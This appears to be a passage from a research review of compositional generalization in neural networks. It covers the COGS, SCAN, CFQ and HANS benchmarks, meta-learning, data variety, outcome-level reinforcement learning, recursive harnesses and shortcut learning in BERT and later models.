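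Scores were much higher, at 83% and 89%, when the training data included subjects with another kind of modifier, as in "a leaf painting the spaceship froze", and both kinds of modifier had the same label in the logical form. Training then showed the network how to write such a modifier for a subject, which comes close to supplying the missing structure. When the new modifiers had their own label, the scores were only 25% and 55%.

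The revised test based on these findings assigns variable numbers at random and scores answers on meaning rather than exact symbols. An answer is correct if it can be turned into the expected formula by consistently renaming its variables and reordering its parts. Random numbers remove a useful clue to word order, so the test is harder than COGS in some ways. Scores are no longer zero on any type, but on modified subjects the LSTM got 13.4% right and the Transformer 4.5%.

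Changing the format can also make a test too easy. One popular version of COGS has no variables and represents "A zebra needs to walk" in a way that means "A zebra needs a zebra to walk", where the two zebras could be different. *ReCOGS* therefore argues that high scores on this version are partly illusory. Even so, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites an earlier result in which accuracy on the structural types rose only from nearly zero to 10% with this format.

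### Whether modified subjects are a fair test

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that the test on modified subjects is unfair. Its training data contain "the cake on the plate" only as an object, so a learner could reasonably conclude that such phrases can only be objects. English has similar restrictions, such as allowing "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat".

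The training data for a new name are more informative. Other names occur as both subjects and objects, so a network only has to learn that "Paula" is a name too. Jabbar and colleagues checked this by giving the one-word example "Paula" a logical form like a verb's, which reduced accuracy on sentences with Paula as the subject from 92% to 3%. When they instead removed all names from subject position in training, accuracy fell to 22%.

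They then added modified subjects to the training data, but only with the preposition "beside". Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 4% to 87%. The network evidently needed training examples of some modified phrases in subject position before it could extend the pattern to others. Loula, Baroni and Lake had found a similar result on SCAN, where a network failed on "around right" unless the training data included that phrase with at least one verb.

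This explains the failure well, but it doesn't fully establish that the test is unfair. The training data of the "jump" split also don't determine the right answer. The two tests differ in how strong an inductive bias the learner needs. Experiments with people could show whether the required bias is reasonable. Kim and Smolensky (2024) taught people a small invented language in which adjectives modified only objects, and found that the participants extended the pattern to subjects more often than expected by chance. Jabbar and colleagues object that adults already have a lifetime of experience with language, and that it is unclear what the participants meant by some of their sentences. They consider it too early to say whether networks generalize as people do.

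### What ordinary pretraining adds

After 2018, researchers designed many specialised architectures to solve SCAN. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) compared them with T5, a general-purpose Transformer pretrained to fill in missing stretches of English text. Without pretraining, the smallest T5 got 1.4% of the "jump" commands right. The same network with pretraining got 84.1%, and the next larger version got 99.5%. The best specialised systems scored between 99% and 100%.

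The specialised systems they tested did not do well on other benchmarks. One of them, CGPS, scored 98.8% on "jump" but 7.1% on CFQ's hardest splits, less than half the score of an ordinary LSTM. Pretraining helped more broadly. It raised the smallest T5's score on these splits from 21.4% to 28.0%, and the largest pretrained T5, with 11 billion parameters, reached 40.9%.

The largest T5 scored highest, at 42.1%, when combined with an intermediate representation, a simpler format that a program converts into the final query. The best earlier system scored 18.9%. For "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", the final query needs four separate statements about who directed what. The intermediate representation groups them as "{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}", which is closer to the English. This format added only 1.2 points to the largest T5's score, well within the margin of error, so nearly all of the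 improvement came from pretraining and size.

Pretraining made performance worse on SCAN's longer outputs. The smallest T5 fell from 19.4% to 10.9%, and the largest got 2.0%. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly helps a network recognize similar words, which the "jump" test requires, and would help less with new arrangements of phrases.

### Words the network already knows

A simpler explanation for T5's success on "jump" is that the word appeared many times in its pretraining text. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) argue in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* that this exposure invalidates the test. They draw a comparison with the "wug test", in which children hear an invented word and have to give its plural. A child who says "wugs" must be using a rule, but a child who gives the plural of a real word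 such as "slug" might simply remember it.

The researchers therefore replaced the held-out words in COGS with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. When they trained T5 on the modified data, its accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. In a stricter version, they gave each held-out word a new embedding, and accuracy fell to between 6% and 32%. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found the same pattern in other networks. Replacing the words sharply reduced the scores of pretrained networks but not of networks without pretraining, to which every word is new anyway.

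T5 got 70% to 78% of sentences right when they used the invented strings in the same role as in training. It got 74% to 80% right on the lexical generalization types, which used the strings in new roles. Its difficulty was therefore with the strings themselves, and the new roles seem to have added no further difficulty. Familiar words did raise the original score, but the lower score without them does not show that T5 was bad at recombining the strings.

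With new embeddings, in the best of three variants, T5 got 79% right in familiar roles and 37% in new ones. But pretraining itself seems to lower scores with new embeddings. A small T5 without any pretraining got 75% of the generalization set right, while the fully pretrained version got 28%. Kim and colleagues report that more pretraining tended to do more harm, though the trend was irregular, and a version pretrained on 100 million words and word pieces scored highest, at 79%.

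One of the SCAN experiments by Patel and colleagues suggests how a network can fail even after it has learned the rules. They first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original "jump" training set. The network generalized very poorly when the second round of training could change all of its weights, but nearly perfectly when that round could change only the embeddings and the output layer. New embeddings may therefore fail in T5 partly because further training does not connect them properly to what the network has already learned.

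Exposure to the test words also cannot explain all the benefits of pretraining. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on languages other than English, or even only on computer code, significantly improved performance on SCAN and COGS, which are both in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made performance worse.

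Jabbar and colleagues recommend pretrained models for these tests. A pretrained T5 got 76% of the modified subjects right on the revised version of COGS, where Transformers trained from scratch got less than 5%. They argue that a network can learn from ordinary text where phrases can occur in English, but not how to write logical forms, so it still has to combine the two. Kim and colleagues had already argued that testing pretrained models addresses a different question from the original one, which was whether a learner can infer an unseen use of a word from other words. Both are reasonable ways to interpret T5's score.

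The problem also arises with images. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied networks that match pictures with captions. On synthetic data, accuracy fell steadily as the pairings of objects and properties in the test became less familiar from training.

### Which failures remained

The table sorts the original failures by what happened to the scores of general-purpose networks. It leaves out systems designed for a particular test.

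| Outcome | Original failure | Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished or nearly so | "Jump" seen only alone (SCAN) | 1% | Nearly 100% | More verbs, or pretraining |
| | New roles for known words (COGS) | 41% | 95% | Longer training, other settings |
| | Held-out pairs of functions (string edits) | 72% | 96% | Longer training, position codes |
| Shrank | Longer commands (string edits) | 50% | 85% | Longer training, position codes |
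| | Deeper nesting (COGS) | Near 0% | Above 25% and 35% | Longer training examples |
| | Hardest splits of CFQ | 19% | 42% | Pretraining and size |
| Largely persisted | Longer outputs, original limit (SCAN) | 21% | 20% | Position codes |
| | Hardest splits of SCAN | 6% | 15% | Pretraining |
| | Modified subjects (COGS) | 0% | 21% | Varied word positions |

Most of the failures that disappeared were on tests that put a new word in a familiar pattern. The training data showed the whole pattern with other words, and networks could extend it to the new word once they had enough varied data or enough training. Two of the three failures that persisted were on tests that require something no training example contains, such as the clause "jump around left thrice" or a subject with a modifier. Small additions to the training data, such as subjects modified with "beside", largely removed these failures,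 which suggests that the networks could represent the structures but did not infer them from the original data.

Insufficient data cannot explain the two persistent failures on SCAN. Furrer and colleagues list a specialised system, LANE, that scored 100% on both the longer outputs and the hardest splits. Its designers gave it separate modules for finding the parts of a command and translating them, and it would have needed substantial changes to work on CFQ.

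## Experiments that train networks to recombine

In the replications, networks got better at recombining when researchers changed a test's data or settings. Other researchers have set out to train networks to recombine. They have given networks practice in working out new languages, widened the range of combinations in the training data, rewarded complete answers, and used a language model to split long tasks into short ones.

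### Practice on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem they had raised in 2018. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at learning. Each problem is a small artificial language, and training works as follows:

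1. A program invents a language with four words for coloured circles and three function words. Each function word has a random rule for repeating or rearranging the outputs of the words next to it.
2. The program writes 14 study examples, which pair phrases with their correct outputs, and ten queries, which are other phrases in the same language.
3. The network receives the study examples and a query as one long input, and outputs a row of circles.
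4. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring this row closer to the correct answer.
5. The next language gives the words new meanings.

The network, a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, trained on 100,000 languages, going through the full set 50 times. It couldn't do well by memorizing that "dax" means red, because "dax" might mean blue in the next language, or be a function word. It had to get the meanings from the study examples and combine them. For the test, the researchers froze the weights and used a language outside the training set, so the network could learn about that language only from its input.

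In the test language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED. "Blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN. "Kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED. "Kiki" applies after the other two, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. A fourth colour word, "zup", appears only by itself in the study examples, like "jump" in SCAN.

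Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who could see the study examples while they answered. The participants got 80.7% of the queries exactly right, and 72.5% of those that required longer outputs than the study examples. These scores exclude five other people who failed attention checks.

The best of ten trained networks answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable output. When the researchers instead sampled outputs according to the network's probabilities, it got 82.4% right overall and 77.8% of the longer ones, close to the human scores. The similar error rate is unsurprising, because they had trained this network on correct answers and typical human mistakes in roughly the proportions they had observed. A symbolic model with the correct rules and the same tendencies to err predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

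The network did better in a second experiment, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven phrases without seeing any examples. Most people translated each word as one circle and kept the circles in the order of the words. After training on some participants' guesses, the network predicted the others' guesses better than the symbolic model did, which shows that it can learn human preferences that nobody has written down as rules.

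Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN and COGS by changing the meanings of existing words from one training item to the next. In one item, for example, "walk" might mean LOOK. The table shows accuracy with and without this practice:

| Test | Same Transformer, ordinary training | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" seen only alone (SCAN) | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| "Around right" held out (SCAN) | 48.87% | 99.96% |
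| "Opposite right" held out (SCAN) | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| 18 lexical types (COGS) | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The network trained with meta-learning got nothing right on SCAN's longer outputs or on the three structural types in COGS. The method also uses some knowledge of the language, since swapping words of the same type requires knowing which words share a type. The "jump" test was partly meant to test whether a network could learn this on its own.

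Lake and Baroni attribute both the successes and the failures to what the training languages had in common. The network can handle a query unlike any of the study examples if the language as a whole resembles the training languages. They do not expect meta-learning alone to help with a new kind of language. The method therefore still depends on the training distribution, which now consists of languages rather than phrases.

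### New phrases for the released network

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a released version of Lake and Baroni's network that had been trained only on correct answers. They kept the rules and study examples of the test language and used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 new queries. They tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The choice of assignment should make no difference to a learner that follows the rules. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

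In one of the failures, the query differs by a single word from one that the network handles well. Lake and Baroni's test includes "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the first "zup" with a colour word that the study examples use more widely, such as "wif". If "zup" is yellow and "wif" is green, the correct answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN YELLOW GREEN. The network gave the correct answer under 1,993 of the 4,320 assignments, or 46%. Under another 1,045, its answer fit a second reading, in which "blicket" applies last. The paper's figure of at most 70% accuracy counts both answers as correct. The other 1,282 answers fit neither reading.

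Accuracy also depended on the colour assigned to "zup", although the colours are only labels. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow.

Lake suggested privately that the fixed order of the study examples might have caused the errors. The paper records no other response from Lake or Baroni. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, the number of correct answers rose to 2,785, or 64%. The order therefore explains some of the errors, but it carries no information about the language, so it shouldn't affect a systematic learner.

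Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. In training, every function word had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn new repetition rules within that range, though less reliably as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or once. It failed even when the query was identical to a study example and it only had to copy the answer. No training output had more than eight circles, so the failure at nine may resemble the problem Transformers have with longer outputs on SCAN, but that doesn't explain the failure at one.

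New networks trained without any rules that produced four circles couldn't reliably learn such rules at test time, even though they had trained on rules that produced three and five.

The failures outside the range from two to eight confirm a limit that Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged. The results on the 100 new queries weaken their claim more, because the words and rules were all of kinds the network had practised. But some of the 25 queries that the network never got right may be ambiguous. Lake and Baroni note that when two of their rules apply to the same phrase, the one listed first takes precedence, but the network never receives the list. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network on the new queries, but they did not test people on them.

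Goodale and Mascarenhas also question whether the method is really meta-learning. In more typical meta-learning, the network continues to adjust its weights on each new task, so it can learn words that were not in its original vocabulary. Lake and Baroni's network cannot do this, and Goodale and Mascarenhas consider its training closer to pretraining. They also suggest that a wider range of practice may not be the remedy. Large language models also learn from examples in their input, but GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task.

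The basic result extends to at least one other task. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network that had practised on many tasks performed well on combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples.

### Larger networks, more data and more varied data

A simpler approach is to use a larger network or training set. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested whether larger pretrained language models were better at translating new combinations into formal queries. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarizes their results. When fine-tuned, larger models generally did the same as smaller ones or worse. With fixed weights and examples in the prompt, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still worse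 than smaller fine-tuned models. Prompt-tuning, which trains only a short list of numbers placed before the input, sometimes did better than fine-tuning. The benefit of size had also varied between earlier tests of T5, whose largest version did best on CFQ but poorly on SCAN's longer outputs.

Adding training data usually adds two things at once, more examples and more kinds of example. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, separated them by extending the earlier work on added verbs in SCAN. They trained Transformers from scratch on SCAN's "around right" split and on GeoQuery, a collection of questions that people wrote about geography. They created additional examples with new primitives and trained every network for the same number of steps. The table shows accuracy on new combinations:

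| Training data | SCAN, "around right" | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 42.4% |
| Twice the data | 73.0% | 45.9% |
| Same size as above, but many more primitives | 96.1% | 43.6% |
| 20 times the data, with many more primitives | 99.4% | 47.9% |

The second and third rows show results for training sets of the same size. On SCAN, the more varied set led to much better results, although it contained fewer examples of each new primitive. On GeoQuery, it led to slightly worse results, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. New primitives are only part of the difficulty in GeoQuery, so this kind of variety helps less there.

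According to Zhou and colleagues, varied data help because they make memorization harder, as the extra verbs in SCAN do. Repetition makes memorization easier, and when the team deliberately repeated examples from the original GeoQuery data during training, accuracy fell from 42% to 25%.

Training on a wider range of lengths also helped networks handle longer examples. In an expanded version of SCAN that allows any number of clauses, networks trained on examples of at most 62 symbols were about 15% accurate on examples up to twice as long. When the training examples had up to 250 symbols, accuracy was over 80% on examples again up to twice as long, even though the outputs were much longer.

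In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested the quantity and variety of training images separately. Each image has two properties, such as shape and colour, that the network must identify. With four shapes and four colours, for example, training might include two colours for each shape, which makes eight of the 16 possible combinations. If each of those eight appears at eight positions and 12 rotations, the training set has 768 images. The researchers could then increase quantity by adding more images of the same eight combinations, or increase variety by adding new shapes, colours and combinations.

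Adding variety helped the networks with the remaining combinations, but adding pictures alone did not. With little variety, the networks relied on accidental features of the training set. With more, their learned features distinguished the properties but did not represent them additively. The networks represented a picture approximately as the sum of a part for its shape and a part for its colour only when variety was high. The experiments gave the networks an advantage by selecting the best version of each from its score on the test combinations, so a poor choice of when to stop training is unlikely to explain why extra pictures alone did not help.

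Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that increasing the amount of data and the size of an ordinary network was enough to produce compositional generalization. Although this sounds like the opposite conclusion, more data in their experiments meant more distinct tasks, which is a form of variety.

Each task is built from modules, which are grids of numbers. In one version there are 16 modules, and a task uses up to three of them, each multiplied by one of six strengths. Three modules can be chosen in 560 ways, and varying their strengths gives more than 120,000 tasks. The chosen grids, added together, define a small network that turns an input into an output. The network being trained receives the input and a description of the task, and has to produce the same output. Because the added grids feed into a nonlinear step, the outputs are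 not simply sums of one term per module.

Networks performed better on held-out tasks when they trained on more tasks and, given enough data, when they were larger. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks scored 1.00 on held-out tasks, where 1 is perfect, whether the task description listed the modules directly or named them in a sentence, and 0.97 when they received only examples of the task. The number of training tasks needed to reach a high score grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

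Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network of this type can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. Memorizing each task separately would require far more neurons, because the number of tasks grows much faster. The proof shows that a compact general solution exists, but not that training will find it, though the experiments suggest that it often does.

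Training must still include every module, and no group of modules may appear only with one another, just as the cells of the price grid had to be connected. The researchers could ensure this because they generated the tasks themselves and could draw unlimited new examples. Ordinary data can fall far short of these conditions. Uselis and colleagues found that in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, most of the adjective-noun pairs they examined never occur, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

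### Rewards for complete answers

Ordinary training on SCAN or COGS scores the network on each symbol it predicts. An output with one wrong symbol out of 30 counts as nearly right, although exact match counts it as a failure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu instead trained language models on whether the complete answer was correct.

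Training began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning from the start was unstable. The model then produced eight answers to each training input, each of which received a reward. Training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. In the simpler version, the reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The other version gave partial credit for containing the right primitives and for arranging them in the right pattern. For example, the pattern of JUMP JUMP LTURN is one action twice, then a different one.

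The table shows exact-match accuracy for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Supervised training only | Reward for exact match | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer outputs (SCAN) | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
| "Turn left" seen only alone (SCAN) | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| New query templates (GeoQuery) | 50.4% | 52.5% | 52.1% |
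| Longer queries (GeoQuery) | 43.2% | 45.9% | 46.2% |
| Hardest splits (CFQ) | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

Both rewards improved accuracy on every test, and they did the same for Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. Most gains were only a few percentage points. The two rewards usually gave similar results, so the model rarely needed feedback beyond whether its answer was right.

The first column shows a larger change on CFQ. With supervised training alone, Llama averaged 81% on the three hardest splits and Qwen 79%, nearly twice the 42% that the largest T5 reached in 2020. Better pretraining probably accounts for much of the improvement. The models' pretraining text may also have included parts of CFQ, which had been public for several years before they appeared.

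Fu and Liu's own analysis suggests that the rewards did little to improve the models' underlying ability to recombine. They had Llama produce ten answers to each test input and counted the input as solved if any answer was correct. On SCAN's longer outputs, the model with supervised training solved 23.8% of inputs, and the models trained with the two rewards solved 23.8% and 24.4%. On the hardest CFQ split they tested, all three solved between 83% and 84%. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give a correct answer on its first try when it could already produce one.

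This can still be useful, since a user usually wants one answer rather than ten. After supervised training, the models' mistakes tended to contain sequences of symbols that were common in the training outputs, and reinforcement learning weakened this tendency. But reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes produces. On SCAN's longer outputs, about three quarters of the commands remained unsolved even with ten attempts, and accuracy fell further as the outputs grew longer.

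### Programs that divide the task

The remaining approach changes the system around the network as well as its training. A harness is the software around a language model that manages its context, its tools, and its calls to itself or other models. Many harnesses put the full history so far into each new prompt. On a long task, the prompt eventually becomes unlike those the model was trained on, even if every step would be easy by itself.

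Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained models to use harnesses that keep each prompt familiar. They mainly studied the Recursive Language Model, which stores a long text in a programming environment outside the prompt. The main model writes code that picks out parts of the text, sends each part to another language model call, and combines the results.

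Suppose the text is a list of several thousand questions, and the task is to count the ones about a place. The main model can write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to another model call for labeling, then adds up the labels. If the list is eight times as long, the loop makes eight times as many calls, but each call still receives 50 questions. Zhang and colleagues describe such a task as locally in-distribution, because each call is the kind the model can handle, even though the whole task is new.

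One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model with 30 billion parameters on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the model trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and was tested on texts of 2 to 4 million. With the Recursive Language Model harness, performance on long texts rose along with performance on short ones. Without a harness, the same model often did better on the short texts but improved less on the long ones.

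Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the harness helped by comparing it with one that could write code but could not make further calls to a model. The code-only harness was enough for tasks that code alone can solve, such as tracing connections in a network of nodes. It did worse when the model had to read and judge many passages, which requires calls as well as code.

The trained model also transferred its strategies to different material. For example, after training to find documents with a similar writing style, it got better at finding similar mathematical problems. Both tasks involve ranking documents, so the main program could stay much the same while the individual calls handled the new subject.

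Transfer was weaker when the new tasks did not share this structure. After training on the short tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight harder benchmarks rose from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as the 22.6 it had scored without a harness. The score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 46.1 to 48.5.

Training designed for the eight benchmarks produced a larger gain. The researchers gave Anthropic's Opus 5.5 separate examples from each benchmark and asked it to propose a program that could solve the task. Opus then built artificial tasks with different content that the same program would solve. Qwen3.8-27B worked through these tasks with the program as a hint, and the researchers trained it on its successful attempts. The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5, up 12.4 points (26.9%) from the original score. Much of RLM-27B's knowledge of how to divide the tasks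 therefore came from Opus 5.5, which had seen examples of them. Reinforcement learning on the artificial tasks without hints gave an average of 52.9.

### Whether the network does the composing

In the counting example, ordinary code does the repeating and adding, and that code works for a list of any length. Good performance on a longer list therefore doesn't show that the network could process the list itself. In SCAN, the network has to do the combining itself, without a program that repeats JUMP for it.

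But the network has to write a suitable program, and it doesn't always do so. When the researchers also trained the network in Pi, a harness similar to those in common coding tools, it learned strategies such as reading a fixed part of the text or writing out long lists by hand, which worked on short texts but failed on long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, its programs for long tasks closely resembled successful ones from training. The network had learned a way of dividing the task that still worked on longer tasks, and the code handled the additional length.

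The combined system can therefore generalize compositionally even if the network inside it cannot. This is enough for someone who needs to process a long document, but it doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks as a theory of the mind, because part of the system handles symbols by explicit rules.

How work is divided can greatly affect a model's success on chains of tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given them separately. They joined random sets of four into chains, in which the model had to solve each task to receive the next. If the four attempts were independent, it should have completed about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one continuous history.

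The researchers then trained it to solve one task and pass the rest to a new copy of the whole harness with an empty history. After this training, it completed 77.5% of the chains. Suggesting the same strategy in the prompt had lowered the rate to 47.2%, so the model had to learn how to divide the work. The same additional training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model had solved the separate tasks only 57.7% of the time, and passing them to new copies could not make up for the missing skills.

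## Simple constructed tests of models trained on natural data

A tester can't be sure that any held-out combination is new to a model pretrained on a large part of the web. Researchers therefore often guess which shortcut could explain a model's high benchmark score, then construct examples on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

The sentence-pair benchmarks that Linzen criticized test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2019, researchers commonly trained networks for this task on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks did well on MNLI partly by checking whether the second sentence reused the words of the first. A network using this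 shortcut would correctly predict that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would wrongly predict that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the shortcut and only 261 contradict it, so training does little to discourage the shortcut. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can handle these pairs with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else.

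The researchers built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. In half of the pairs the second sentence follows from the first, and in the other half it does not. The templates target three related shortcuts. The table shows how BERT, a leading pretrained Transformer of the time, did after fine-tuning on MNLI:

| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if it is... | A pair on which the shortcut fails | Accuracy when it works | Accuracy when it fails |
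|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete phrase or clause of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI, and three older networks scored between 67% and 77%. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, the older networks scored between 1% and 11%. Guessing would get half of those pairs right, so the older networks were consistently making the same mistake.

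McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, and chose nouns that could plausibly do or undergo each action. Rare words and odd meanings can't explain the errors. Some sentences are hard for people too. Online participants got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the participants did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), which suggests they were not using the shortcuts.

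BERT got every pair wrong in which the two sentences differ only by swapping subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and Mary has the same form. Yet earlier work had found that the same pretrained network was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. The researchers concluded that BERT probably represented the difference, and that it had not learned from MNLI how the difference matters for inference.

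Retraining supported this. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the MNLI training set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of the test. It might only have memorized the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates held out. BERT still got every held-out swap of subject and object right. But when they held out passive pairs whose first sentence implies the second, and kept those whose first sentence doesn't, accuracy on the held-out type fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut in place of the old one, that a passive sentence never implies the second sentence.

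### One hundred copies of BERT

The original study tested one trained copy of BERT. In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small final layer that chooses the label.

| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
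|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, shared words, second sentence doesn't follow | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The last three rows show types of pair included in the second row. Each type has 1,000 test pairs, so the choice of pairs can account for only a few points of difference. On MNLI, in contrast, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 copies correctly labeled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs.

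Training on MNLI did not determine which rule the copies would learn, an example of underspecification. This also limits what one can conclude from the first study, because it tested only one copy. That copy got 16% of the shared-word pairs right, but another might have got 5% or 55%. The failure itself was not luck, however, since even the best copies did badly on passives, and no copy got more than 14% right on the pairs that test unbroken runs of words.

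The copies seem to have learned distinct solutions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) took the five copies that did best on the shared-word pairs and the five that did worst, and tested networks whose weights lay between those of two copies. Blending two copies that relied on the shortcut usually gave another network that worked well, but blending one of them with a copy that generalized better usually did not.

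McCoy and colleagues contrast this variation with language learning in children, who hear very different sentences and still arrive at much the same grammar. The researchers suggest that a stronger inductive bias, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence, would make networks more consistent.

### What became of the HANS result

Larger networks improved more on some kinds of word overlap than on others. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. Among those that were at least 85% accurate on their own benchmark, the best scores on HANS were 98.9% for shared words, 70.3% for unbroken runs of words and 71.2% for complete phrases. Always answering "follows" would score 50% on a balanced set of pairs, so the last two scores leave much of the problem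 unsolved.

Better training data helped more consistently. Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, a higher-quality collection of sentence pairs. The model was only 78.3% accurate on new pairs from WANLI, but it stayed accurate on every part of HANS.

More recent models show the same dependence on training. The table puts their scores beside those of BERT and of people:

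| Test taker | MNLI | HANS, follows | HANS, doesn't follow | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned on part of MNLI | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), fine-tuned on part of MNLI | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 91% | – | – | 82% |
| Online participants | 92% | 75% | 77% | 76% |

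The figures for Llama and Qwen come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026). These models match human performance on MNLI but score below chance on pairs where the shortcut fails. The paper's method, which uses written descriptions of the right and wrong approach during training, raised their scores on those pairs to 47.5% and 50.3%.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and GPT-4o did much better than the fine-tuned models. One reason may be that it never had to fit MNLI's peculiarities. But it is also much larger, and its pretraining text may have contained HANS, which had been public for years.

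A higher HANS score can also come from a new bias. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o each sentence along with a diagram-like representation of its meaning. Its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The representations exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "doesn't follow" more often. That helps on HANS, where the typical error is answering "follows" when the correct answer is "doesn't follow".

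Training can make BERT itself rely less on the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches a training set for features that predict the label by accident and then trains the network to rely on them less. On pairs that share words but whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while its MNLI score fell by less than one point. The results still varied widely between copies, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

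Another test removes information instead of rearranging it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from benchmark sentences and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. On MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept 72% of its advantage. GPT-4o kept 56%, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%, after a correction for each model's tendency to favour one answer. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is a drop in accuracy from 74% to about 53%, where guessing gets 33%.

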